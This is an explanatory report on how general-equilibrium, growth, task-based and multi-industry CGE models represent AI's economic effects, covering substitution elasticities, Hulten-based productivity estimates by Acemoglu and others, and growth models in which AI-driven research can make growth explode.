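# Can general-equilibrium and growth models represent the economy-wide effects of advanced AI?

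## What the models are and what they are asked to do

Economists who study how advanced AI could affect a whole economy mostly use two kinds of model. A general-equilibrium model determines all prices and quantities together, so that its markets are consistent with one another. A growth model describes how capital, labour and technology change output over years or decades. Léon Walras made the first attempt at a general-equilibrium system in 1874, and Kenneth Arrow, Gérard Debreu and Lionel McKenzie gave the theory its modern form in the 1950s. Modern growth theory largely starts from a model that Robert Solow published in 1956. The two kinds overlap, since a typical growth model is a general-equilibrium model with very few markets and a long time span.

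### Two markets and one pool of workers

The simpler method, partial equilibrium, analyzes one market and holds the rest of the economy fixed. An invented example shows how far its answers can differ from those of general equilibrium. An economy has 50 accountants and 50 builders. Each worker produces one unit of service a day, and households want the two services in equal amounts. Software then doubles each accountant's daily output. An analyst who looks only at accounting finds that 25 accountants can now meet the old demand, and concludes that the other 25 are out of work.

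But accounts now cost half as much, so households have money left over and want to spend it on more of both services. Fifty builders cannot meet the extra demand, so building firms offer higher wages and some accountants become builders. They stop switching once wages are equal in both trades and households again get equal amounts of the two services, at about 33 accountants and 67 builders. Output of each service has then risen by a third, to about 67 units a day, and a day's wage also buys a third more. About 17 people have changed trade and nobody is unemployed.

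That favourable result depends partly on the example's assumptions. Workers find building jobs without a long search and are competent at them. Households also spend everything they earn, so unsold labour is always matched by unmet demand for something else, and a general slump in spending cannot happen.

### Capital, diminishing returns and ideas

A production function is an equation that links inputs to output. In the simplest case it is Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labour. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a survey of models of AI and growth, starts from a function with constant returns, which means that doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Firms that compete for inputs pay each unit of an input its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit. With constant returns, these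 payments add up to total output. The labour share is the fraction of output paid to workers.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, firms raise the ratio of machines to workers by σ percent. When σ is below 1, an input that becomes plentiful earns a shrinking share of income, and the scarce input limits output. The shares stay constant when σ is exactly 1, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. The households in the example above wanted accounts and building in fixed proportions, so σ was zero.

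Solow's model adds one rule for capital. Households save a fixed fraction s of output, which becomes new capital, while a fixed fraction δ of the existing stock wears out each year:

change in K = sY − δK

As an invented example, suppose the workforce is constant, output equals the cube root of capital, 20 percent of output is saved, and 5 percent of capital wears out each period. With 8 units of capital, output is 2, and saving and wear are both 0.4, so the capital stock stays the same. Doubling capital to 16 raises output by only 26 percent, because the same workers now share twice the machines. Saving rises to 0.5 but wear rises to 0.8, so the stock shrinks back towards 8. If the saving rate rises permanently to 30 percent, output climbs by about 22 percent, to 2.45, and then stops growing.

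The limit is stricter when σ is below 1. Trammell and Korinek write the production function as Y = F(AK, BL), where A is the efficiency of capital and B the efficiency of labour. In this case, output per person cannot rise above a ceiling set by B, however much capital the economy accumulates. Raising A does not lift the ceiling, because more efficient machines have the same effect as more machines. An economist who represents AI only as better capital therefore gets a modest gain in output and wages, and a labour share that drifts up towards 100 percent, the opposite of the recent trend. This is one reason most modellers of AI change the production function itself, usually by dividing production into tasks that either labour or capital can perform.

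Incomes keep growing in the standard model because B rises. Solow assumed that technology improves at a steady rate, without explaining why. Jones (2015) argues in *The Facts of Economic Growth* that this "surely goes too far", because more people searching for ideas make discoveries more likely. Paul Romer's 1990 model supplied an explanation. Ideas are nonrival, meaning that every factory can use the same design at once, whereas a lathe can only be in one place. Doubling the workers and machines doubles output with existing designs, so any new designs raise output further. Later models in this line, called semi-endogenous, add that ideas get harder to find.

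### Two percent a year

On a balanced growth path, all variables grow at constant rates indefinitely. Output, capital and effective labour (workers multiplied by their efficiency) grow at the same rate, so the ratio of capital to output and the labour share do not change. Nicholas Kaldor listed the regularities that underlie this path in 1961, and Jones and Romer (2010) restate them: sustained growth in productivity and in capital per worker, a stable return on capital, a stable ratio of capital to output, and stable shares of income. In Jones's US figures, however, the labour share fell from an average of 65.8 percent between 1948 and 2000 to 61.3 percent in 2012.

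The growth rate has been steadier. US income per person rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, at 2009 prices, or about 2 percent a year. Jones finds growth of 1.76 percent a year for 1870–1929 and 2.23 percent for 1929–2007, and says that theorists from Solow onwards designed their models with this steadiness in mind.

Most of the growth in the models comes from total factor productivity (TFP), the part that economists understand least. TFP growth is the growth in output that increases in capital and labour do not explain. Output per hour in US private business grew by 2.5 percent a year between 1948 and 2013. Jones attributes 2.0 points of this to TFP, 0.3 to changes in the workforce, including better education, and 0.1 to a higher ratio of capital to output. (He counts the extra capital that results from higher productivity as part of TFP's contribution; other accounting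 methods attribute more growth to capital.) Because TFP is a residual, it includes more than inventions. For example, the share of American doctors and lawyers who were white men fell from 94 percent in 1960 to 62 percent in 2008. Jones and three co-authors estimated that the better use of talent behind such shifts explains 15 to 20 percent of the growth in output per worker over that period.

Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, draws a cautious lesson for AI from the record of 2 percent growth, because electricity, engines, antibiotics, transistors and the internet did not visibly change the long-run rate. Perhaps the economy needed all these inventions just to stay at 2 percent. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, starts from the same record and still considers an acceleration distinctly possible, though he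 expects weak links, the tasks that machines cannot yet take over, to delay it.

A longer record shows that growth has sped up before. In Jones's earlier data for Western Europe and the United States, income per person doubled between the year 1 and 1820, from about $600 to about $1,200, and then rose more than twentyfold in two centuries. A model fitted only to the years since 1870 is built to settle at 2 percent growth, so its return to 2 percent after a burst of growth from AI is weak evidence that the real economy would do the same.

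### Level effects and growth effects

The higher saving rate in the Solow example produced a level effect, a one-off rise in output. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the rate of growth. Free software would have a level effect. Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, so if other tasks cannot easily replace software, making it free would raise output once by roughly that share, and growth would then return to its former rate.

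A one-off gain in output and a lasting rise in growth are hard to tell apart over a short horizon. As an illustration, suppose AI raises output in one economy by 8 percent by 2030 and has no further effect, while in another it raises annual growth from 2 to 3 percent from 2026 on. In 2030, output is 8 percent higher than it would have been without AI in the first economy and about 4 percent higher in the second. By 2060, the gain is still 8 percent in the first economy but has reached about 39 percent in the second.

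In the middle scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), GDP in 2030 is 8.3 percent above its no-AI path. Spread evenly over four years, that is roughly 2 extra percentage points of growth a year. The figure is compatible with either a lasting increase in the growth rate or a one-time rise in the level of GDP, after which growth returns to its earlier rate. The paper does distinguish between these effects for research. A one-time increase in research effort eventually raises the stock of ideas to a higher level, adding a little to growth each year along the way, but the long-run growth rate stays the same.

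### Types of model

| Type | What it determines | Usual horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Growth model | Output, capital, wages and the labour share along a long-run path | Decades, though some AI scenarios cover only a few years |
| Computable general-equilibrium (CGE) model | Prices, output and trade for many industries, before and after a change such as a tariff | Usually several years, long enough for industries to adjust |
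| DSGE model | The path of output, inflation and interest rates after a shock | Quarters to a few years |
| Central-bank forecasting model | The expected path of inflation and unemployment, and their response to policy | One to three years, with longer simulations |
| Agent-based model | The joint result of many simulated households and firms that follow rules | Whatever the modeller chooses |

DSGE stands for dynamic stochastic general equilibrium. Conversable Economist's *The Future of DSGE Models in Macroeconomics* (2016) explains that "dynamic" means the model shows the economy evolving over time, and "stochastic" means that random shocks hit it. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, describes current DSGE models as a competitive economy with distortions such as monopoly power and prices or wages that adjust slowly. Unlike the other models in the table, agent-based models do not require markets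 to clear.

Olivier Blanchard (2018), a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, instead proposes five classes of general-equilibrium models, sorted by purpose: foundational models that make a deep theoretical point, DSGE models that serve as a common core, policy models, "toy" models for a quick first pass at a question, and forecasting models. A policy model has to fit the data and reproduce the effects of past policies, while a toy model only has to make one mechanism clear. In Equitable Growth's *There Is an Old Joke About Economists, Keys, and Lampposts*, Brad DeLong objects that Blanchard himself finds the present DSGE core too unrealistic, and that economists should use the other four classes until somebody builds a better core.

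Blanchard's classification is useful even if that dispute remains unsettled. The two-input equations that Trammell and Korinek survey are good toy models in his sense, but they are unsuitable for forecasting next year's unemployment rate.

### Possibilities, scenarios and forecasts

The least demanding use of a model is to show that an outcome is possible. Trammell and Korinek's survey covers models in which AI lowers growth, raises it permanently, accelerates it without limit, or drives output to infinity at a finite date. They add that infinite output is physically impossible, and that the interesting case is an economy that follows a similar path until land or energy runs short. A possibility result needs consistent assumptions and a clear account of which assumption produces the result. It doesn't show how likely the outcome is, and neither would counting the published models in which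 growth explodes.

Comparing scenarios requires more of a model. Korinek and colleagues run one model under modest, substantial and extreme assumptions about AI, without assigning probabilities to them, and GDP in 2030 comes out 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent above its no-AI path. The comparison is only as good as the model's links from assumptions to outcomes. It can still hold if the model omits something that affects all the scenarios alike, but this model leaves out any fall in spending by people who lose their jobs, which would affect them unequally. The omission hardly matters in the modest scenario, where unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, so the omitted effect could be large.

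Policymakers often need this kind of comparison too. New Monetarism (2017), an economics blog, describes a study that used the Federal Reserve's FRB/US model to compare two central banks. One could cut interest rates without limit, while the other had to stop at zero and rely on asset purchases and promises about future rates. These substitutes were generally enough unless the recession was unusually severe and persistent. The study assumed a recession and did not predict whether one would occur.

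A forecast also has to give a scenario's probability. For AI, this requires a judgement about how fast capabilities and adoption will move, as well as a model of their economic effects. Blanchard, in advice DeLong reproduces in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, recommends statistical models where accuracy is the aim, and such models depend on the future behaving like the sample. Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults what they expect from AI, and the median answers, when fed into the model, gave results close to the substantial scenario. This is useful evidence about expectations, but it does not make the scenario a forecast.

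### Which omissions matter

Whether an omission is harmless depends on the question and the date. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics, and largely for that reason they stop at 2030. They also account for the time capital takes to adjust. In the long run of standard models, firms can always build more machines, so the return on capital goes back to its usual level and all the gains from AI end up in wages. Before 2030 capital adjusts more slowly, so its owners keep part of the gains. Using the long-run assumption for a four-year question would overstate how much workers gain from AI.

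A recession next year would depend heavily on debt, slow-moving wages and the central bank's response, and hardly at all on robotics or the long-run supply of capital. A growth model that assumes full employment cannot produce an ordinary recession. Trammell and Korinek assume that everyone has a job, and suggest interpreting a collapse in wages in their models as widespread unemployment. This interpretation is reasonable for long-run questions, but it doesn't show when the unemployment would occur.

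A model of growth in 2060, by contrast, can leave out the business cycle with little loss of accuracy, but leaving out robots, research or natural resources could make its answer worthless. US income per person fell by nearly 20 percent in four years during the Great Depression, yet by 1939 it was passing its previous peak, and the slump is only a small dip on Jones's chart of 150 years.

Three other doubts about these models are harder to resolve by choosing the right time horizon. One is that in most growth models people in effect trade goods for goods, without money, so a general shortage of spending cannot arise. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model, which has no sticky prices, cannot generate a spiral in which disruption reduces demand and so destroys more jobs.

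Another doubt concerns frictions, the obstacles that keep markets from adjusting immediately. In the invented economy, accountants became builders overnight. If retraining takes years, an economy can stay far from the model's equilibrium for a long time, and many workers would experience the transition rather than the equilibrium.

The last doubt is about abrupt change. Robert Lucas argued in the 1970s that relationships economists estimate under one policy regime will shift when the regime does. The Minneapolis Fed's *Modern Macroeconomic Models as Tools for Economic Policy* likewise says that such relationships are useful for forecasting only while the regime stays fixed. A big enough change in technology raises the same problem. Trammell and Korinek's rewritten survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), places the change in regime at the point where capital becomes a close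 enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. Estimates from past data put the elasticity of substitution between the two at no more than 1, but past data cannot show whether AI will push it higher. Some economists respond with models that have several equilibria, so that the economy can follow different paths. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The Future of Macroeconomics* argues that each path must still satisfy the requirements of general equilibrium, which may not hold while an economy is moving from one regime to another.

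## Modelling automation task by task

In task-based models, machines can take over work that people used to do. AI can then lower the labour share, whereas in the two-input model with σ below 1, better capital could only raise it. Joseph Zeira published an early task-based model in 1998. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) added the creation of new tasks for workers, and much later work on AI builds on its model.

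### Which tasks machines do

In a task-based model, output comes from a long list of tasks, such as writing contracts, driving lorries and checking invoices. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, combines them with a formula in which Y is total output and y is the output of a single task:

Y = [sum over all tasks of y^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Economists call this a constant-elasticity aggregate because the same σ applies between any two tasks. Here σ measures how easily one task replaces another, whereas in the two-input model it measured how easily capital replaces labour. Acemoglu sets σ at about 0.5, following an estimate by Humlum. At that value, an economy that doubles its supply of contracts but has the same number of lorry drivers produces far less than twice as much output.

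Within a single task, labour and capital are perfect substitutes. Firms therefore give the whole task to whichever costs less per unit of output, and labour keeps it only if

wage ÷ output per worker < rental cost of a machine ÷ output per machine

Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and processes 10 insurance claims in that time, while a machine rents for $50 an hour and processes 20. A claim costs $3 with the clerk and $2.50 with the machine, so the firm automates. If many firms do the same and clerks' wages fall to $24 an hour, a claim costs $2.40 with a clerk, so the firm hires clerks again. A general-equilibrium model has to solve for the wage and the division of tasks together because each depends on the other.

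Acemoglu orders tasks from those that suit machines best to those that suit people best. Capital does the tasks up to a threshold, and labour does the rest. Automation moves the threshold so that capital takes over some of labour's tasks. This happens when machines get cheaper or when they get better at tasks just beyond the threshold.

### Productivity, wages and the labour share

Automation affects wages in two opposite ways. Through the productivity effect, it lowers costs and raises output, which increases demand for the tasks people still do. Through the displacement effect, it pushes workers out of the automated tasks and into the remaining ones, where the extra competition lowers their pay. Either effect can be larger, so wages can rise or fall.

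The balance depends heavily on how fast firms can add capital. Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks and σ = 0.5. Machines do four tasks that people cannot do, and workers do the other six and receive 60 percent of income. An AI system then lets machines do one of the workers' tasks at a quarter of the labour cost. The table shows the effects, as calculated for this report.

| | Before | After, with the same stock of machines | After firms have built more machines |
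|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 108 | 132 |
| Wage | 100 | 82 | 121 |
| Labour share | 60% | 45% | 55% |

At first, firms must take machines from other tasks to run the AI system, and the displaced workers crowd into their five remaining tasks. Output rises by 8 percent, but the wage falls by 18 percent. Machines are now scarce and earn a high return, so firms build more of them until the return falls back to its old level. By then the wage is 21 percent above its starting level. The labour share stays below 60 percent throughout.

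Acemoglu derives the general result that automation must raise the average wage if the rental cost of capital is constant, but can lower wages if it drives that cost up. Standard models have a constant return on capital in the long run. But Acemoglu notes later work with co-authors in which households have more general preferences and the return tends to rise after automation, so even a lasting fall in wages is possible. Fixing the return on capital in a model therefore rules out such a fall by assumption.

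Even when AI helps workers with a task without taking it over, much of the benefit goes to others if σ is below 1. More productive workers increase the supply of the tasks they do, which lowers the prices of those tasks and offsets much of the gain in wages. Acemoglu shows that if σ equals capital's share of income, about 0.4 in the United States, higher worker productivity doesn't raise wages at all. At σ = 0.5, his wage equation implies that a 10 percent gain in every worker's productivity raises wages by only about 2 percent if the capital stock and the division of tasks stay the same.

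Several experiments found that AI helps the weakest performers most, but the same price effect means it could still widen pay gaps. Acemoglu gives an example in which low-skill and high-skill workers share some tasks, and AI makes both groups better at those tasks, especially the low-skilled. The tasks then need fewer people, so all the high-skill workers move to more complex tasks, and some low-skill workers have to follow them. The pay gap now depends on the complex tasks, where the difference in skill is larger, so inequality rises. The example shows only that this outcome is possible, but it means that an experiment within one occupation cannot settle how AI will affect pay across the economy.

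### New tasks for labour

Automation alone would leave people with fewer and fewer tasks. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, innovators also create new versions of existing tasks, and people have the advantage in these new versions. Suppose that, after firms in the ten-task economy have built their extra machines, a new version replaces one of the four original machine tasks, and workers can do it more cheaply than machines did the old one. The labour share then rises from 55 to 65 percent, and the wage also rises.

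In a shorter research brief with the same title, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) describe a force that could keep the two processes in balance. Automation raises productivity more than it raises wages, so labour becomes cheap relative to what it produces, and inventing tasks that use labour becomes more profitable. They add that this force is not guaranteed to be strong enough, and the past few decades suggest it can weaken. In a later article, Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to separate displacement from the creation of new tasks. They attribute the slower growth of employment over three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth.

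Forecasters of AI's effects therefore need an assumption about new tasks, but they have little to base it on. Acemoglu leaves beneficial new tasks out of his estimate for AI, although he says they could raise productivity more than cost savings in existing tasks would. He argues that current AI research does not focus on creating them. He also makes a calculation, which he calls very speculative, for harmful new tasks such as manipulative advertising and the arms race in computer security. In it, GDP appears to rise by 2 percent while welfare falls by 0.72 percent.

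### Weak links

When σ is below 1, even a task that becomes free adds a limited amount to output. At σ = 0.5 the production formula reduces to

1/Y = sum over all tasks of 1/y

and a task's share of total cost, s, equals Y/y. If the task becomes free and its output unlimited, its 1/y falls to zero and drops out of the sum. What remains is (1−s)/Y, so output rises by the factor 1/(1−s) as long as the inputs to all other tasks stay the same.

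The gain is larger if workers can move. In an economy where labour is the only input, a fraction s of the workforce used to do the task that is now free. Once these workers spread over the remaining tasks, each task has 1/(1−s) times as many workers as before, and output rises by that factor a second time, for a total gain of 1/(1−s)².

| Cost share of the free task | Other inputs fixed | Labour the only input, and mobile |
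|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | output rises 2.0 percent | output rises 4.1 percent |
| 50 percent | output doubles | output quadruples |

Jones's remark that infinite software would make Americans just 2 percent richer corresponds to the top left figure and is a good approximation for a small task at σ = 0.5. With other inputs fixed, free software would raise output by 0.7 percent at σ = 0.25 and 6.2 percent at σ = 0.75, so the gain is modest in all three cases. The value of σ matters much more for a task that accounts for half of all costs, where output would rise by 26 percent at σ = 0.25, double at σ = 0.5, and increase eightfold at σ = 0.75.

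The strength of the weak-links argument depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between links. Jones says that making 17 of the 20 links in a chain infinitely strong can have modest effects. But if the links have equal cost shares and σ is 0.5, output would rise nearly sevenfold with the other inputs fixed. The gain falls to about a quarter only if σ is near 0.1. Weak links are therefore a strong reason to expect little from automating a few tasks, but a much less reliable one once AI can do most of them.

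Computers offer some evidence that σ is low. Jones points out that people now carry about 100 million times as many transistors in their pockets as in the early 1970s. Yet on his chart, information technology's share of value added has stayed between about 3 and 4.5 percent since the mid-1980s, because prices fell so fast. Jones also applies the argument to single jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, and when machines take over some of a job's tasks, the rest can become more valuable. Uber drivers are in a weaker position, because a self-driving car does the whole job.

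### Hulten's theorem and two estimates from 2024

A forecaster who expects only small changes does not need σ. Charles Hulten showed in 1978 how improvements in one part of a competitive economy with constant returns add up to a change in TFP. A small cost saving in a task raises TFP by the percentage saved times the task's share of GDP. For example, saving 10 percent on a task worth 3 percent of GDP raises TFP by 0.3 percent. Prices will change and workers will switch tasks in response, but the forecaster can ignore both. In a competitive equilibrium an extra worker adds the same value everywhere, so moving a few workers makes almost no difference to total output.

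Acemoglu used the theorem to estimate AI's effect on US productivity over ten years. From a study by Eloundou and colleagues he calculated that AI could affect 20 percent of US labour tasks, weighted by pay. Svanberg and colleagues had examined computer vision and found that automation would pay for itself in 23 percent of exposed tasks, and he applied that figure to all of AI. Two experiments, one on writing and one on customer service, suggested an average saving of 27 percent of labour costs. Since labour is only a little over half of total cost, this came to 14.4 percent of total cost:

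0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

This is a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over the decade, or about 0.06 percent a year. Acemoglu regarded it as an upper bound because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Success on these tasks is simple to measure, as with code that either runs or crashes. Diagnosing a persistent cough is harder to learn because doctors often never find out for certain what the right answer was. Acemoglu assumed that savings on hard tasks are a quarter as large, which lowered the TFP gain to 0.53 percent.

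Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put higher numbers into the same formula in 2024 and got a gain ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets both estimates beside the three scenarios that Korinek and colleagues published in 2026:

| | Tasks exposed | Share automated | Cost saving | Labour share | TFP gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
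| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in 10 years | 0.07 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.68 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 in logs (26%) | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years | 0.12 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 in logs (36%) | 60% | 3.1% in 6 years | 0.51 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 in logs (55%) | 60% | 13.4% in 6 years | 2.10 points |

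The second column measures slightly different things across the papers. For Acemoglu and for Aghion and Bunel, it is the share of exposed tasks that firms can profitably automate, while for Korinek and colleagues it is how far AI has spread within the affected tasks. The table still shows where the tenfold gap of 2024 came from. Aghion and Bunel assumed three times as many exposed tasks as Acemoglu, about twice the share worth automating and savings 50% larger, and these differences multiply.

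Both 2024 estimates are now dated. The experiments behind the 27 percent appeared in 2023 and tested the AI systems of that time, and a finding about computer vision is weak evidence on when language models will become cost-effective. The formula is less dated, because anyone can replace an input and see what changes. A separate OECD estimate, summarized in *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI* (Lennox and Dixon, 2026), put the gain at 0.4 to 1.3 percent a year in the United States and the United Kingdom, depending on how fast firms adopt AI. Acemoglu's figure is well below that range, and Aghion and Bunel's is inside it.

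### When the changes are large

Hulten's formula uses a task's cost share from before the improvement. That share changes as the task gets cheaper, so the formula can be badly wrong for a big improvement. For example, a task might account for half of all costs in an economy where labour is the only input and σ = 0.5. If AI cuts the task's cost by 90 percent, the exact rise in output is 131 percent. Multiplying the cost share by the percentage saving gives 45 percent. Measuring the saving in logarithms, as Korinek and colleagues do, gives 216 percent, because the calculation keeps the task's share at 50 percent when it actually falls to 24 percent.

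For small changes these differences almost disappear. With Acemoglu's inputs, the exact answer in the same kind of economy is 0.69 percent, compared with his 0.66 percent. Even in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the product of the four inputs is 14.4 percent, compared with 13.4 percent in their full simulation. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore so low because of his inputs and the effects he excludes, not because of the approximation.

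One of these exclusions is the improvement of tasks that machines already do. Acemoglu calls this the deepening of automation and gives IT security, inventory control and automated quality checks as examples. He leaves it out because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. He cites Eloundou and colleagues, whose measure of exposure to AI is negatively related to measures of exposure to robots and of routine manual work.

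That is a reasonable argument about chatbots, but Acemoglu says his estimate applies to all of AI, and AI can also make robots and existing software more useful. The omission could be as large as the estimate. If AI made information technology a quarter cheaper, and information technology is 4 percent of the economy, TFP would rise by 1 percent under Hulten's formula. Deepening also becomes more important over time. If AI takes over a task in the third year of a forecast, a better system that arrives in the sixth year deepens that automation. A forecaster who counts each task only once, at the savings measured in early experiments, misses those later gains. Acemoglu also leaves out AI's effects on science, which he considers unlikely to be large within ten years.

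### Many industries at once

A model with a single national output cannot show which industries shrink or where their workers go, so modellers build tasks or occupations into a CGE model with many industries. The World Bank has done this with MANAGE, which Beyene, Britz and colleagues describe in *The MANAGE-WB Applied General Equilibrium Model of the World Bank* as a model of one open economy with multiple sectors, institutions and factors of production. The World Bank classes it as recursive-dynamic, meaning that a computer solves it one year at a time and each year's investment adds to the next year's capital. Modellers use it in more than 50 countries, according to Gmyrek in *How to measure the economy-wide impact of AI*.

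Gmyrek, a researcher at the International Labour Organization (ILO), worked with the World Bank to add the ILO's index of each occupation's exposure to AI to the model. According to a UN session summary, the new version represents AI as a bundle of capital made up of data, software and other intangible assets, instead of simply raising productivity. Adopting AI therefore costs money, and the model's budget limits restrict how much of it an economy can afford. How easily AI replaces other inputs varies between industries.

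The first application was to Poland. The World Bank's *AI could boost Poland's economy by up to 12% by 2035* (2026) estimates that AI could raise GDP by 1.3 to 12.1 percent, depending on how fast firms invest, how quickly workers adapt and what the government does. Only 8 percent of Polish firms now use AI. The gains tend to go to owners of capital, as the simple task model predicts.

TVP World, a Polish broadcaster, reports that in a scenario with mobile workers and supportive policy, employment in finance and insurance falls 24.8 percent below its baseline, while construction gains jobs because AI needs buildings and other infrastructure. Poland's overall shortfall in 2035 is then only 3,000 jobs, but it is 341,000 if workers rarely change industry. The shortfall therefore varies roughly a hundredfold with the assumption about worker mobility, which an index of exposure to AI does not measure.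 Outsiders cannot yet check how the modellers turned exposure scores into productivity gains, because Gmyrek says the paper documenting the method is still to come.

Lennox and Dixon have documented a comparable model of Australia, with 45 industries and 97 occupations. They treat each occupation as a large set of tasks and give firms three ways to do each task: a worker alone, a worker with AI services, or equipment with AI services and no worker. Firms pick the cheapest, so the model determines the shares of assisted and automated work. Bekkers and colleagues had to set the automated share themselves in an earlier study of AI and trade.

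In Lennox and Dixon's main simulation, AI raises Australian GDP by 29.8 percent in the long run, which they take to mean roughly two decades. Workers use AI in 46.7 percent of the tasks that people originally did, and machines take over another 9.1 percent completely. Together these make up more than half of the tasks, whereas Acemoglu's first two inputs multiply to less than 5 percent. Lennox and Dixon also use a longer horizon than Acemoglu, treat the exposure scores as the technology's long-run potential, and assume that only cost slows its adoption.

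Only about a third of the increase in GDP comes from performing tasks better. The rest comes from investment in more capital, as in the right-hand column of the ten-task example, and from shifts between industries. Because households have to pay for that investment, their consumption rises by only 16.2 percent, which is a better measure of their gain than the increase in GDP. Few people change occupation, but the work within occupations changes by the equivalent of two thirds of everything workers now do. The model fixes the number of people in work, so nobody is unemployed.

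Lennox and Dixon do not know how much AI improves each task, so they draw the improvements from a statistical distribution that they fit to the exposure scores. The shape of this distribution matters more than the usual elasticities. When they make its tail fatter, so that AI is enormously better at a few more tasks, the gain in GDP roughly doubles. Average savings from experiments, such as the 27 percent that Acemoglu used, give very little information about that tail.

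## Adding AI that speeds up research

Acemoglu's estimate leaves out AI's effects on science, so it describes only a one-off rise in output. AI that helps with research could have a larger effect, because new ideas raise output across the economy and may also make further ideas easier to find. Whether and how soon growth would then speed up depends on a few parameters that economists have estimated only roughly.

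### Ideas get harder to find

Most of this work starts from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and c is a constant. λ measures the returns to research effort. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate of technology. In practice λ is probably lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some experiments can't start until others have produced results. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by 41 percent. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero, the same number of researchers produces slower growth as technology advances.

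Growth stays constant only if the number of researchers rises fast enough to offset this. The long-run growth rate of A is then λ/β times the growth rate of L. Bloom and colleagues estimated λ/β at about one third in 2020, so 3 percent more researchers each year sustain 1 percent growth in technology. Each time technology doubles, the economy needs eight times as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate. Economists call the model semi-endogenous because research produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. If the number of researchers stops rising, growth slows towards zero.

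### When technology supplies the researchers

Now suppose AI does the research, so that computers replace L in the equation. If people still do much of the production and the workforce is constant, output rises in proportion to A, and so does the stock of computers that firms can afford. Technology then affects its own growth in two ways. A higher A pays for more research, which adds a factor of A^λ, and it makes ideas harder to find, which adds A^(−β). Setting A to 1 today and writing g0 for today's growth rate gives

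growth rate of A = g0 × A^ε, where ε = λ − β

The sign of ε determines what happens. The table shows the growth rate in an invented economy that starts at 5 percent a year.

| ε | Today | After 50 years | After 90 years | After 99 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 5% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 10% | 50% | 500% |

With ε = 0.2 and an initial growth rate g0 of 5 percent a year, technology takes about 13 years to double for the first time, and each later doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before. These intervals shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into 100 years. In general, A becomes infinite after 1/(ε × g0) years, so if growth starts at 100 percent instead, it takes only 5 years. In both cases, the growth rate takes half of that time to double, so there would be little early warning in economic statistics.

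The right starting speed depends on what A measures. TFP in the whole economy grows by a percent or two a year, but AI software improves much faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level of ability. The estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, and a continuous growth rate of 100 percent a year corresponds to 2.7-fold. The same feedback could therefore cause an explosion after a century in one model and after five years in another.

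### Automating production and automating research

Trammell and Korinek distinguish between AI that takes over production and AI that takes over research. If machines do all production, including building more machines, output is A × K, where K is the stock of machines and A is now the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Output grows exponentially even if A never changes, because the stock of machines can grow without more workers. If A also improves at a steady rate, the growth rate rises at roughly that rate. With a 2 percent annual improvement in A, growth of 10 percent a year would become 20 percent after about 35 years. Growth accelerates without limit, but output is still finite at every date.

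Scarce land and minerals would slow this process, but growth could still be far faster than in the past. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income. If their share stays constant at 5 percent and machines earn the rest, long-run growth is 20 times the rate of technological progress, or 20 percent a year when technology improves by 1 percent a year. Growth no longer accelerates indefinitely in this case. Resources would limit growth much more if they are hard to replace and their share of income rises.

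Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2019 that output can even become infinite at a finite date while people still do part of the work in both production and research. Trammell and Korinek reduce the argument to two equations:

Y = A × K^α

growth rate of A = c × K^ξ × A^(−β)

Here α is the weight of capital in production and ξ is its weight in research. Better technology raises output, and firms invest part of the extra output in capital, which raises output again. If capital stays proportional to output, both end up proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). At α = 1/3, for example, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises output by 1.5 percent. Substituting this into the research equation gives ε = ξ/(1−α) − β, so growth explodes if

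ξ/(1−α) > β

If AI does all the research, ξ equals λ and the condition becomes α > 1 − λ/β. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of λ/β is one third, so capital's weight in production would have to exceed 0.67, compared with a US capital share of about 0.4. But Ekerdt and Wu argue that the average ability of researchers fell as the profession expanded, which made the returns to research look worse than they are. AI labs could avoid this decline in ability by running many copies of their best model. Ekerdt and Wu's corrected ratio of 0.6 lowers the required capital weight to 0.4, so revising one uncertain estimate moves the economy from well below the threshold to roughly at it.

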